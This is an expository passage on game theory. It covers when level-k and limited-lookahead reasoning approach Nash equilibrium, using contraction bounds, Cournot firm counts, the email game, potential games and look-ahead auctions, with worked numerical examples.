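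Suppose that each agent chooses a number, such as a speed. Let $b$ be the largest response slope in the game, so that if no other agent changes its action by more than $d$, no best response changes by more than $bd$. Write $a^k$ for the agents' level-k actions, $a^*$ for an equilibrium, and $\|a - a'\|$ for the largest difference between any one agent's actions in $a$ and $a'$. Level-k actions are best responses to level-(k−1) actions, and equilibrium actions are best responses to each other, so

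$$\|a^k - a^*\| = \|BR(a^{k-1}) - BR(a^*)\| \le b\,\|a^{k-1} - a^*\| \le \dots \le b^k\,\|a^0 - a^*\|$$

If $b$ is below 1, each level shrinks the remaining distance at least by the factor $b$. Banach's fixed-point theorem adds that the game then has exactly one equilibrium. To get from a starting distance $D$ to within $\delta$ of it, a planner needs at most

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log(D/\delta)}{\log(1/b)} \right\rceil$$

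levels. Cutting the error to a hundredth of its starting size takes 7 levels when $b = 0.5$, 44 when $b = 0.9$ and 459 when $b = 0.99$. Cutting it to a ten-thousandth takes only about twice as many. So precision costs little, but a slope close to 1 costs a great deal. Neuman and Tuschmann (2026), in *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs*, prove the same bound for a broad class of static and dynamic games, in which an agent's action can be a whole path over time.

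To find out whether a game qualifies, a designer can look at the second derivatives of the utilities. Weinstein and Yildiz (2002), in *Impact of Higher-Order Uncertainty*, give a test for smooth utilities with a single peak:

$$b_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{\max |\partial^2 u_i / \partial a_i \partial a_j|}{\min |\partial^2 u_i / \partial a_i^2|} < 1$$

The numerator measures how strongly agent $j$'s action changes agent $i$'s incentive to move. The denominator measures how sharply agent $i$'s utility falls as its action moves away from its optimum. For example, suppose a driver choosing speed $a$ has utility $-(a-s)^2 - w(a-c)^2$, where $s$ is the driver's preferred speed and $c$ is the speed of the car alongside. The slope is $w/(1+w)$, which is 0.5 if matching the other car matters as much as the driver's own preference, and 0.9 if it matters nine times as much.

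A planner can also check how close it is to the equilibrium without knowing the equilibrium. If one more round would move no action by more than $\delta$, the equilibrium is at most $\delta/(1-b)$ away, because that round would move the actions by at least $1-b$ times their distance from it.

### Two firms and then three

The standard example is the *Cournot duopoly*, in which two firms each choose how much of the same good to produce. Let the price be $1 - q_1 - q_2$ and let production cost nothing. Firm 1 earns $q_1(1 - q_1 - q_2)$, so its best response is

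$$BR_1(q_2) = \frac{1 - q_2}{2}$$

The slope has an absolute value of 1/2, and each firm produces 1/3 in equilibrium. In the table below, level-0 firms produce nothing, and both firms reason at the same level.

| Level | Output per firm | Distance from 1/3 | Deviation gain | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/64 | 0.125 |
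| 3 | 3/8 | 1/24 | 1/256 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 1/48 | 1/1024 | 0.117 |
| Equilibrium | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |

The distance halves with each level, exactly as the bound allows. The gain from deviating falls faster, to a quarter of its previous value each time, because profit is nearly flat around its peak. Here the gain equals the square of the distance between a firm's output and its best response. At level 3, for instance, a firm produces 3/8 when its best response is 5/16, so switching would raise its profit by (1/16)² = 1/256.

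Profits do not improve as steadily. Two level-1 firms each produce as if they had the market to themselves, which drives the price to zero. Two level-2 firms together happen to produce the monopoly output and earn more than at equilibrium.

A firm's loss from reasoning at a low level also depends on its rival. Against a rival that plays the equilibrium, a level-1 firm earns a quarter less than it could, but a level-3 firm earns only 1.6% less.

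Now add a third firm. If both rivals raise their output by one unit, the best response falls by a full unit, so the slope is 1 and the bound no longer shrinks. Level-1 firms again produce 1/2. Level-2 firms expect their two rivals to fill the whole market, so they produce nothing. Level-3 firms expect an empty market and produce 1/2. Equilibrium output is 1/4, and every level misses it by 1/4, no matter how long the firms reason. The deviation gain also stays at 1/4, which is as much as a monopolist's entire profit. (When all three produce 1/2, the formula gives a negative price, as if the firms had to pay to get rid of the surplus.)

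According to Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012), Theocharis published the result in 1960 that the equilibrium is stable with two firms, play oscillates with three, and the equilibrium is unstable with more. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz, in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*, point out that Palander had already stated this in Swedish in 1939. They also trace the instability to the error in total output. With $n$ firms, differences between the firms' errors halve every round, but the error in total output is multiplied by $-(n-1)/2$, which is −1/2 for two firms, −1 for three and −3/2 for four.

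With four firms, further reasoning can therefore move output away from equilibrium, where each firm produces 0.20. If level-0 firms each produce 0.21, level-1 firms produce 0.185, level-4 firms 0.25 and level-8 firms 0.46. Level-9 firms produce nothing, and higher levels alternate between 1/2 and 0. The level-0 firms, which do no reasoning, are closest to equilibrium. For five or more firms with equal costs, Cánovas and colleagues prove that every starting point leads to this cycle unless the firms' total output exactly equals the equilibrium total from the start.

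With unequal costs, the pattern is more varied but still simple. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, prove that when the price is linear and the firms revise at the same time, their outputs approach either an equilibrium or a two-period cycle. At high levels, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on whether $k$ is odd or even. In one example from Cánovas and colleagues, three firms have a unit cost of 0.5 and a fourth has a unit cost of 0.2. Play alternates between a round in which only the fourth firm produces, making 0.1, and one in which it produces 0.4 and the others produce 0.2 each.

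A slope below 1 is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. If the three expensive firms have a unit cost of 0.8 instead, they leave the market after the first round and the cheap firm settles at its monopoly output of 0.4, which is an equilibrium.

A planner can also avoid the three-firm cycle by making smaller revisions. If each firm moves only halfway from its old output to its best response, the firms go from 0 to 1/4 in one round and stay there. A cognitive hierarchy, in which each firm expects its rivals to be a mixture of lower-level firms, has a similar effect. If the average level is $\tau = 1.5$, level-2 firms produce 0.20 and level-3 firms produce 0.23.

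### Beliefs about beliefs

Weinstein and Yildiz prove a theorem that also contains $b^k$, but their agents reason without limit and play an exact equilibrium. The limit is on how much an outside observer knows about the agents' beliefs.

In their version of the duopoly, the price is $\theta - q_1 - q_2$ and the firms are unsure of $\theta$, the strength of demand. Firm $i$'s first-order expectation $E_i[\theta]$ is its own estimate. Its second-order expectation $E_iE_j[\theta]$ is its estimate of firm $j$'s estimate, and so on. Substituting one best response into the other again and again gives the equilibrium output

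$$q_i = \frac{E_i[\theta]}{2} - \frac{E_iE_j[\theta]}{4} + \frac{E_iE_jE_i[\theta]}{8} - \dots$$

An observer who knows only the first three expectations can predict the firm's output to within 1/8 if outputs lie between 0 and 1.

If everyone is certain that $\theta = 1$, and certain that everyone else is certain, every expectation equals 1. Adding up the series term by term then gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16, the same values as the level-k outputs in the table, so the two theorems are easy to confuse. They give different errors when the observer knows every belief at every order. The observer's error is then zero, but a level-3 firm is still 1/24 away from equilibrium because it has stopped reasoning.

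For general games, Weinstein and Yildiz state their condition in terms of beliefs and call it *global stability under uncertainty*. If an agent's beliefs about what the others will do change while its beliefs about $\theta$ stay fixed, its best response must move by at most $b$ times the size of that change, for some $b$ below 1. The size of the change is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn the old belief into the new one. When the agent is certain of the others' actions, this condition reduces to the slope condition.

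Under global stability, if two versions of an agent have the same beliefs up to order $k$, their equilibrium actions differ by at most $b^k$ times the largest possible difference between equilibrium actions. If an agent's beliefs change only above order $k$, it sees the others' beliefs change only above order $k-1$. If this moves the others' actions by at most $\Delta$, the agent's own action moves by at most $b\Delta$. Repeating this step $k$ times gives the factor $b^k$. Weinstein and Yildiz caution that the number of orders required may still be too high to be useful in practice.

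When the slope exceeds 1, the weights grow instead of shrinking. In their second example, the agent's action depends on its $k$-th order expectation with weight $b^{k-1}$. If $b = 2$, the tenth-order expectation counts 512 times as much as the first, so an observer who is wrong about it may badly mispredict the action.

### When best responses jump

So far, a small change in the others' actions has caused only a proportionate change in the response. But when there are only a few discrete actions, the best response may stay the same and then switch completely to another action.

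In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree and the mismatcher wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players randomise half and half. Suppose level-0 players of both kinds show heads:

| Level | Matcher | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heads | Heads |
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Heads | Heads |

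Level 4 repeats level 0, so the cycle never ends. At every level, one player is certain to lose and could be certain to win by switching, so the gain from deviating is as large as possible. A population spread evenly over four consecutive levels would play heads half the time and look like an equilibrium, although nobody in it randomises.

Games with several equilibria fail in another way. None of them can satisfy the slope condition, since that condition implies a single equilibrium. In the *coordinated attack* game, two players each decide whether to attack, and an attack succeeds only if both take part:

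| | Attack | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | $\theta,\ \theta$ | $\theta - 5,\ 0$ |
| **Hold back** | $0,\ \theta - 5$ | $0,\ 0$ |

Let $\theta = 2$. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other player attacks with probability at least 0.6. If level-0 players attack with probability 0.7, every higher level attacks, and each player gets 2. If they attack with probability 0.5, every higher level holds back, and each gets 0. Both outcomes are exact equilibria, so neither testing for profitable deviations nor adding levels would reveal a badly chosen level-0 rule.

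Rubinstein's *email game* (1989) makes this choice depend on very high orders of belief. *Finite-Order Implications of Any Equilibrium* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2003) gives a version with the payoffs above. The value of $\theta$ is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and only player 1 observes it. If $\theta = 2$, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives, but each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. The players then decide, each knowing only how many messages its own computer has sent or received.

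A player who has counted ten messages knows that $\theta = 2$, knows that the other knows it, and so on through ten orders. Even so, in the only equilibrium nobody ever attacks:

1. If $\theta = -2$, attacking loses whatever the other does, so player 1 holds back.
2. If player 2 has received nothing, the probability that $\theta = -2$ is 2/3. Attacking would then yield −7, and it would yield at most 2 otherwise, so player 2 holds back.
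3. If player 1 has sent one message and received no answer, the probability that the message got lost is 2/3. Player 2 then holds back, by step 2, so attacking yields at most $\tfrac{2}{3}(-3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(2) = -\tfrac{4}{3}$. Player 1 holds back as well.
4. The calculation in step 3 repeats for every higher number of messages.

If we replace the bad state with a very good one, with $\theta = 6$ instead of −2, the same reasoning in reverse leads everyone to always attack. After ten messages, players in the two versions have the same first ten orders of belief but take opposite actions. Global stability fails here because a player's best response flips when the probability that the other attacks crosses 0.6.

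Players with limited anticipation can do better than equilibrium players in this game. Suppose level-0 players attack whenever they know that $\theta = 2$. Each further level of reasoning makes players wait for one more message, so level-k players attack once they have counted at least $k+1$ messages. Two level-3 players who have each counted about ten messages both attack and get 2, whereas equilibrium players get nothing. The level-3 plans are not quite an equilibrium, because a player who has counted exactly four messages would do better not to attack. This happens less than 5% of the time, and avoiding the mistake would add only 1/16 to a player's expected payoff, as calculated before the exchange starts.

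Weinstein and Yildiz generalize the result of the email game. An action is *rationalizable* if it survives repeated deletion of every action that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining actions. If the payoffs could take a rich enough set of values, a prediction is robust to unknown high-order beliefs only if it holds for all rationalizable actions. In a Cournot market with enough firms, even a tiny doubt about demand, at an arbitrarily high order of belief, leaves every output from zero to the monopoly level possible.

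### Guarantees that do not need small slopes

Some games have a structure that can replace the slope condition. In a *supermodular* game, actions are ordered from low to high, and an agent's best response never falls when the others choose higher actions. The coordinated attack is an example, because one player's attack makes attacking more attractive to the other.

In such a game, suppose all level-0 agents choose the lowest action. Level-1 actions can't be lower than that. Level-2 agents respond to actions at least as high as those level-1 agents expected, so their actions can't be lower than level-1 actions. The same argument applies at every later level, so actions never fall from one level to the next, and with continuous utilities they approach an equilibrium. This is the lowest equilibrium, because no level's actions can exceed those in any equilibrium. Starting from the highest action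 gives a falling sequence that approaches the highest equilibrium.

A planner that runs both sequences therefore always has a lower and an upper limit on every equilibrium action. If ten cars choose among five speeds each, either sequence stops within 40 rounds, because every round before the last raises or lowers at least one car's speed by at least one step. The planner still doesn't know which equilibrium the other drivers have in mind, though, and if the two sequences stop far apart, it still has to choose.

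Golub and Morris (2020), in *Expectations, Networks, and Conventions*, analyse a supermodular game in which the limits always meet, but convergence may be slow. Each agent wants to be close to an external target and to the average of its neighbours' actions, to which it gives weight $\beta$, so the response slope is $\beta$. Suppose everyone knows the target is 50 and actions run from 0 to 100. With $\beta = 0.9$, ten rounds of response starting from 0 reach only 32.6, and ten rounds starting from 100 get down only to 67.4. With $\beta = 1$ the target no longer matters, so every common action is an equilibrium. If all level-0 agents start at the same action, every higher level repeats it.

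The Cournot duopoly becomes supermodular if one firm's output is measured as a cutback from some maximum. When firm 1 produces more, firm 2 chooses a larger cutback. This fails with three firms, because at least two of them must be measured the same way, and an increase by one of those two still leads the other to decrease.

In potential games, such as the go-or-yield merge, agents that revise their choices one at a time keep raising a shared *potential function*, so they can't cycle. Liu and colleagues note that the Cournot game is a potential game for any number of firms. If the three firms above start from 0 and take turns, they choose 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the first round, 0.31, 0.28 and 0.20 in the second, and 0.26, 0.27 and 0.24 in the third, close to the equilibrium of 1/4 each.

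Level-k agents don't benefit from this, because each level replaces every agent's action at once. A planner that uses truncated iterated best response in a potential game should therefore update the agents one at a time.

If the potential function can rise by at most $R$ in total, and an agent revises only when it can gain more than $\epsilon$, the deviation gain falls to $\epsilon$ after at most $R/\epsilon$ revisions. Making the gain ten times smaller may therefore take ten times as many revisions, whereas under the slope condition it takes a fixed number of extra rounds.

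*Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure for cars at junctions without traffic lights. Each car has its own costs for missing its goal, jerky control and deviating from a reference speed. Each pair of cars also has a safety cost, the same for both, which depends on the distance between them and how fast they are approaching each other. The potential function is the sum of all the cars' own costs and each pair's safety cost, counted once. If one car changes its plan, only its own costs and the safety costs of its pairs change, so the potential changes by the same amount as that car's total cost.

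Under standard regularity assumptions, cars that revise their plans in turn reach a local Nash equilibrium, in which no car gains by a small change of plan. If they compute their best responses only approximately, they reach an ε-approximate equilibrium. The argument requires the safety cost to be symmetric. Chen and colleagues relax this requirement by giving each car a weight for its driving style, but the argument still fails if one driver worries about a near miss that the other does not mind at all. The equilibrium they reach can also depend on the starting plans, since a junction usually has several equilibria.

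### Ignoring distant agents

When slopes are small, a planner can leave out agents as well as rounds. Neuman and Tuschmann place the agents on a *sparse graph*, a network in which each agent is linked to only a few others, even if there are infinitely many agents. An agent's utility depends on its own action and the average action of its neighbours. The contraction constant $\rho$ corresponds to $b$ and must be below 1.

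To plan for one agent, the planner keeps only the agents within $k$ links and solves for an equilibrium among them, as if everyone farther away chose zero. The action it finds for the agent at the centre differs from that agent's action in the full equilibrium by at most

$$2\rho^k M$$

where $M$ is the largest size an action can have.

This works because influence travels only one link per round. If we run iterated best response from zero in both the full game and the cut-down one, the agent at the centre chooses the same action in both for the first $k$ rounds, since nothing beyond the boundary has affected it yet. By the slope bound, its round-$k$ action is within $\rho^k M$ of its equilibrium action in each game, so its two equilibrium actions differ by at most $2\rho^k M$.

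With $\rho = 0.5$ and $M = 1$, eight links are enough for an error below 0.01. How much this saves depends on the shape of the network. In a single line of cars, where each responds to the cars directly in front and behind, eight links in each direction cover 17 cars, whether the line has fifty cars or five thousand. Eight links cover 145 agents on a square grid and more than 13,000 in a branching network where every agent has four neighbours.

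If every agent plans this way and carries out its own part, the resulting actions form an approximate equilibrium of the whole game, and the gain from deviating also shrinks in proportion to $\rho^k$. Neuman and Tuschmann also prove that if the planner already knows the equilibrium actions of the agents on the boundary, it can exactly recover the actions of the agents inside it.

The result relies on agents responding to an average. Adding neighbours to an average does not raise the total slope of the response, whereas Cournot firms respond to the sum of their rivals' outputs, which is why a third firm was enough to break convergence. The theorem also requires utilities that curve downwards in the agent's own action. A choice between going and yielding does not meet this condition, so the theorem applies more readily to cars adjusting their speeds in a queue than to the merge itself. It also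 does not cover networks that change during play, as happens when cars overtake.

### Between level-k and equilibrium

A level-k agent never considers that the others may reason as well as it does, and a Nash agent never considers that they may not. Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, combine the two in a model called *NLK*. Each agent believes that an opponent is naive with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise just like itself. If $\sigma^0$ is the naive strategy, each agent's strategy in an NLK equilibrium $\sigma^*$ maximises

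$$\lambda\, u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^0) + (1-\lambda)\, u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*)$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is a Nash equilibrium, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is level-1 play. Levin and Zhang also define higher levels, at which an opponent is one level lower with probability $\lambda$ and at the agent's own level otherwise. They prove that every finite game has an NLK equilibrium for every $\lambda$.

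Applied to the three Cournot firms, the model stops the endless alternation. Write $q_m$ for the output at level $m$. The condition for an optimum gives

$$q_m = \frac{1 - 2\lambda\, q_{m-1}}{4 - 2\lambda}$$

so each level multiplies the error by $\lambda/(2-\lambda)$ in size, which is below 1 whenever $\lambda$ is. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and naive firms that produce nothing, outputs run 0.33, 0.22, 0.26 towards the equilibrium of 0.25.

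This does not make NLK easier to compute than equilibrium. Except at $\lambda = 1$, the agent's own strategy appears on both sides of the problem, so each level requires solving for an equilibrium instead of a single best response. NLK also brings back the problem of choosing between equilibria. Levin and Zhang discuss a game of chicken in which two "hawks" get 0 each, a hawk gets 70 against a "dove", the dove gets 20, and two doves get 30 each. Naive players are assumed to choose at random. If $\lambda$ is above two thirds, both players choose hawk and get nothing. If it is lower, there are again two equilibria in which one player is the hawk and the other the dove, plus a mixed one, and the model does not select among them.

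It is mainly used to describe people. In the *11–20 game*, two players each request between 11 and 20 dollars and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one dollar less than the other gets 20 dollars extra. If level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players ask for 19, level-2 players for 18, and so on down to 11 at level 9. Level-10 players ask for 20 and level-11 players for 19, so a request for 19 could come from either a level-1 or a level-11 player.

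Levin and Zhang fitted several models to an earlier experiment with this game. NLK with $\lambda = 0.66$ had a mean squared error of 28, compared with 36 for the best mixture of levels 1 to 3 and 137 for Nash equilibrium. When they allowed players to make mistakes, NLK beat a mixture of levels 1 and 2, but a mixture of levels 1 to 3, which has more parameters, fitted better than NLK. On data from a beauty contest, in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, the simplest versions of both NLK and level-k predicted poorly, and Nash equilibrium did much worse.

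## Theorems on looking only a few steps ahead

A planner with a short look-ahead horizon works out the others' responses in full up to a cut-off, then assigns a value to the position it has reached. Lengthening the horizon does not always bring such planners closer to a Nash equilibrium. In some games one step is enough, and in others an agent that looks almost to the end does worse than one that does not look ahead at all.

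### Agents who choose in turn

Suppose that drivers choose routes one after another, each seeing the earlier choices, and that the delay on a road depends on how many of them use it. Groenland and Schäfer (2018), in *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead*, define a *k-lookahead outcome* of such a congestion game. Each agent in turn does the following:

1. It takes the choices of the earlier agents as fixed.
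2. It uses backward induction to find what it and the next $k-1$ agents would do if nobody came after them.
3. It makes its own choice from that solution and leaves the later agents to work out theirs.

Here $k$ counts moves, not rounds of response. With $k=1$ agents are greedy and choose whatever is cheapest at the moment. With $k=n$, the number of agents, play is subgame-perfect. Claude Shannon proposed the same scheme for chess programs in 1950, with a formula for scoring the position at the cut-off. In the routing game, the score is the delay each driver would have if the game ended there. (When players hold hidden cards, a position has no single value to use at the cut-off.)

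Computing subgame-perfect play in congestion games is PSPACE-complete, so complexity theorists believe it is even harder than NP-complete problems. A small $k$ avoids this difficulty. If ten drivers have five routes each, the first driver must consider almost ten million sequences of choices with full look-ahead, but only 125 with $k=3$. The first driver also needs to know the preferences of only the next two drivers instead of all nine.

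The result can move further from equilibrium as $k$ rises, as Groenland and Schäfer show with a small example. Two travellers have the same start and destination. Each can take the metro, which takes 6 minutes, or the only bike, which takes 3 minutes with one rider and 5 with two. The bike ride is followed by a short walk of 1 minute or a scenic walk of 2.

| Route | Minutes if the other takes the metro | Minutes if the other takes the bike |
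|---|---|---|
| Metro | 6 | 6 |
| Bike and short walk | 4 | 6 |
| Bike and scenic walk | 5 | 7 |

If the travellers are greedy, the first takes the bike and the short walk. The second can then take the metro or share the bike, and either option takes 6 minutes. Both results are Nash equilibria, since neither traveller could save time by switching.

With full look-ahead, both replies are still optimal for the second traveller whenever the first takes the bike. Suppose the second traveller plans to take the metro if the first chooses the scenic walk, but the bike if the first chooses the short walk. The first traveller then expects 5 minutes with the scenic walk and 6 with anything else, and so takes the scenic walk. The two plans are subgame-perfect in the game where the travellers choose in turn. But the resulting routes are not a Nash equilibrium of the routing game, because with the second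 traveller on the metro, the first would save a minute by taking the short walk.

Subgame perfection rules out threats that would leave an agent worse off for carrying them out, but the second traveller loses nothing by carrying out this one. The threat disappears without the tie, because the second traveller always takes the metro if it takes 5.9 minutes and always shares the bike if the metro takes 6.1. In both cases the first traveller takes the short walk, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Ties also make full look-ahead hard, since the first traveller has to guess how the second will break them.

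Groenland and Schäfer prove that for one class of games without ties, the outcomes of looking $k$ moves ahead are exactly the Nash equilibria, for every $k$. In these games, all drivers have the same start and destination, and the network is *extension-parallel*, which means it can be built from single roads by repeatedly placing two networks side by side or adding one road before or after a whole network. When another driver joins, every route the earlier drivers use at equilibrium stays in use. So any route a driver picks by looking $k$ moves ahead is also part of the equilibrium for all the drivers, and even a greedy planner reaches a stable outcome.

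The horizon can still change who takes which route. Suppose ten drivers choose in turn between two parallel roads. With $x$ drivers, the first road takes $x$ minutes and the second takes $x+0.5$. For every look-ahead $k$, five drivers end up on each road. With full look-ahead, the first driver takes the first road, which takes 5 minutes. If the first driver looks only nine moves ahead, counting their own, they predict five drivers on the first road and four on the second, so they choose the second road, expecting it to take 4.5 minutes. It takes 5.5 because a fifth driver also ends up there. A greedy first driver would take the first road and finish in 5 minutes, the same as with full look-ahead.

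The theorem fails once the network is more complicated. In Groenland and Schäfer's counterexample, three drivers choose between two roads and then between two more. Greedy drivers take 4.1, 5.2 and 6.2 minutes, in the order they choose. With full look-ahead they take 3.1, 6.2 and 6.2. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria with a total of 15.5 minutes, but full look-ahead saves the first driver a minute and adds a minute to the second driver's trip. On this wider class of *series-parallel* networks, greedy choice still always gives a Nash equilibrium. If delays grow linearly with traffic, that equilibrium's total delay is at most a third above the minimum.

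Greedy choice is less reliable when agents share costs than when they raise each other's costs. Suppose one service costs 1 and another costs 4/3, with each cost split equally among the service's users. Agent 1 can use either, and agent 2, who chooses later, can use only the second. A greedy agent 1 takes the first service and pays 1, although it would have paid 2/3 by choosing the second, which agent 2 then joins. Groenland and Schäfer prove that in games of this kind without ties, only full look-ahead guarantees a Nash equilibrium, since the agent whose arrival matters may be the last one.

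A moderate horizon can also be worse than either extreme. In an adaptation of another of their examples, ten agents choose between a service that costs 10 in total, split equally, and one that costs 11 for a lone user but 2 each for two or more. Greedy agents all join the first and pay 1 each. Agents who look two, three or four moves ahead foresee too few others to share the 10, so they all join the second and pay 2 each. Agents who look six or more moves ahead choose the first service again.

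### Agents who keep revising their choices

Firms that set output and advertisers that bid can revise their decisions repeatedly. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, study *lookahead equilibria* of such games. Each agent looks up to $k$ moves ahead, counting its own, and predicts how the others will reply. At a lookahead equilibrium, no agent wants to change its choice given that prediction. With $k=1$, an agent considers only the immediate effect of its own move, so the lookahead equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. For larger $k$, a lookahead equilibrium may not exist.

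These predictions are systematically wrong. An agent that looks two moves ahead considers only its own move and one reply, so it models the next agent as looking one move ahead. But when the next agent's turn comes, that agent also looks two moves ahead. In general, every agent that looks $k$ moves ahead wrongly expects the next mover to look only $k-1$ ahead.

The Cournot duopoly shows the effect. As before, the price is $1-q_1-q_2$ and production is free, but now the firms revise their outputs in turn and earn a profit at every turn. A firm that looks two turns ahead expects its rival to reply to an output $q$ with $(1-q)/2$. It therefore maximises

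$$q(1-q-q_j) + q\left(1-q-\frac{1-q}{2}\right)$$

where $q_j$ is the rival's present output. The solution is $q = \tfrac12 - \tfrac13 q_j$. If both firms follow this rule, they settle at 3/8 each.

| Look-ahead | Output per firm | Profit per firm | Profits plus consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| 2 turns | 0.375 | 0.094 | 0.469 |
| Very many turns | 0.370 | 0.096 | 0.466 |

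Compared with the Nash equilibrium, two-step look-ahead raises output by 12.5% and the total gain to firms and consumers by 5.5%, while each firm's profit falls by 16%. Each firm produces more because it expects its rival to cut output to 5/16, but the rival stays at 3/8. As the horizon grows, output settles 10.9% above the Nash level.

The mistake costs a firm more if it cares only about its profit after the rival's reply, and not about what it earns in the meantime. In that case, a firm that looks two steps ahead produces 1/2 and a rival that looks one step ahead produces 1/4, as when one firm openly leads and the other follows. If both look two steps ahead, both produce 1/2 and wait for the other to cut output. The price falls to zero, so neither earns anything.

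In advertising auctions, by contrast, Mirrokni and colleagues find that look-ahead removes bad equilibria. Search engines often sell advertising slots by giving the best slot to the highest bidder, who pays the next-highest bid. Suppose a single slot is worth 1 dollar a click to Ann and 1 cent a click to Bob. If Bob bids 2 dollars and Ann bids nothing, Bob gets the slot for free, and Ann would have to pay 2 dollars a click to take it from him. This is a Nash equilibrium, although it wastes 99% of the possible value.

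Mirrokni and colleagues prove that if advertisers bidding for slots look two steps ahead and prepare for the worst possible next move, the slots go to those who value them most in every equilibrium. If the advertisers instead expect a randomly chosen bidder to move next, the total value is always at least a fixed fraction of the best possible. In one example with four slots, the total value is 2.5% below the best possible.

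However, the theorems about look-ahead also assume *balanced* bids, so the comparison is not quite fair. A balanced bid is as high as it can be without leaving the bidder worse off if the bidder one slot up drops their bid to just below it. With a single slot, this rule makes Bob bid 1 cent and Ann 1 dollar even without look-ahead.

The opposite holds in *basic-utility games*, where each player receives the value that its own choice adds for society, given what the other players do. In one example from Mirrokni and colleagues, two players each choose among three actions, B, T and G. The value to society is some large number, say 1,000, if both choose G, and 12 if both choose B. The table shows the calculation of a player who looks two moves ahead while the other player is at B, and who cares only about its payoff after the other player's reply.

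| Move | Payoff before the reply | Expected reply | Payoff after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | T | 6 |
| T | 991 | G | 4 |
| G | 990 | G | 5 |

The player chooses B, and so does the other for the same reason. The value to society stays at 12, and since the 1,000 could be any number, the loss has no limit. Each player also gives up an immediate gain of 985 because it expects a reply that would leave it with 4. Players who looked only one move ahead would go from B to T and then to G, the social optimum, and stay there. The players get 6 each at B and only 5 each at G, and nearly all of the loss falls on everyone else.

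Results for other games lie between these extremes. When drivers revise their routes and delays grow linearly with traffic, the total delay at any equilibrium with two-step look-ahead is at most about 10.5 times the lowest possible. This bound, like the one for greedy choice, does not grow with the number of drivers.

Looking ahead can help agents cooperate without an agreement. Suppose ten agents share a connection that costs 10, while an equally good one costs 1.01. Each pays 1 and would pay 1.01 by switching alone, so agents that look only one move ahead never switch. An agent that looks two moves ahead switches because it sees that the next agent would follow, and each would then pay about 0.51. For games of this kind, Mirrokni and colleagues prove that the total cost is at most $n/k$ times the minimum.

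Agents can converge to equilibrium even when they predict each other's behavior wrongly. *Market Dynamics of Best-Response with Lookahead* (Dvijotham, Rabani and Schulman, 2018) studies a market in which each seller sets the price of one good, and buyers with fixed budgets shift to other goods when one becomes more expensive. Each seller best-responds to a forecast of the other prices. In making that forecast, a seller may assume any number of levels of reasoning for each rival. The forecasts may be inconsistent with each other and may change from round to round. Prices still converge exponentially fast to the unique equilibrium.

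The proof uses two properties of the sellers' best responses. A seller never responds to higher prices by lowering its own, and if all current prices fall by some percentage, the seller's new price falls by a smaller percentage. Suppose every price is at least 80% of its equilibrium value. If all prices were exactly 80% of equilibrium, the new prices would be above 80% by the second property. By the first property, the actual new prices are at least that high. The same argument works for prices that are too high, so the largest percentage error shrinks in every round, whatever the sellers believe.

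An agent can also try to predict the others better by estimating how far ahead each of them sees. Turrini (2018), in *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight*, gives every player a set of future positions it can see, beliefs about what the other players can see, beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. Players value the last positions they can see by averaging over a sample of ways the game could continue. If Ann thinks Charles can see only one of his moves, she predicts that move, however bad it is for him, and plans accordingly. Turrini proves that an equilibrium of this kind always exists and gives a polynomial-time method for finding it. But Ann cannot believe that Charles sees a position she does not see herself, so she still underestimates anyone who looks further ahead than she does.

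### Planning backwards from a horizon

Control engineers usually work with quantities that vary continuously, such as positions and forces. In their standard model, the *linear-quadratic game*, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the agents' actions, and each agent pays for squared deviations from a target and for the square of its own effort. Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, use a small example in which two agents try to keep a number $x$ near zero. If neither acts, $x$ grows fivefold at every step:

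$$x_{t+1} = 5x_t - u_1 - u_2$$

Each step costs agent 1 $x^2 + u_1^2$ and agent 2 $x^2 + 2u_2^2$, so effort is twice as expensive for agent 2.

The agents solve this game by backward induction. Let $P_i x^2$ be the cost that agent $i$ still expects to pay from a state $x$ onwards. At the horizon, $P_i$ is the *terminal cost*, the linear-quadratic version of the value at the cut-off. One step earlier, both agents best-respond to each other, taking these future costs as given. This means solving two linear equations, and the result is that the agents together multiply $x$ by

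$$c = \frac{5}{1 + P_1 + P_2/2}$$

in that step. The costs from that step onwards are then

$$P_1 \leftarrow 1 + c^2 P_1(1 + P_1), \qquad P_2 \leftarrow 1 + c^2 P_2(1 + P_2/2)$$

The agents repeat this until they reach the present, so a horizon of $T$ steps takes $T$ updates. In larger games, matrices replace $P_1$ and $P_2$, but each update still requires solving only linear equations.

With a single agent, this recursion always converges to the solution of the problem without an end, and the terminal cost affects only the last few steps before the horizon. With several agents, the game with a fixed horizon has one equilibrium under standard assumptions, but the endless game may have many. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that its stationary equilibria, in which agents use the same linear rule at every step, are exactly the values of $P_1$ and $P_2$ that the recursion leaves unchanged. The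 example has three:

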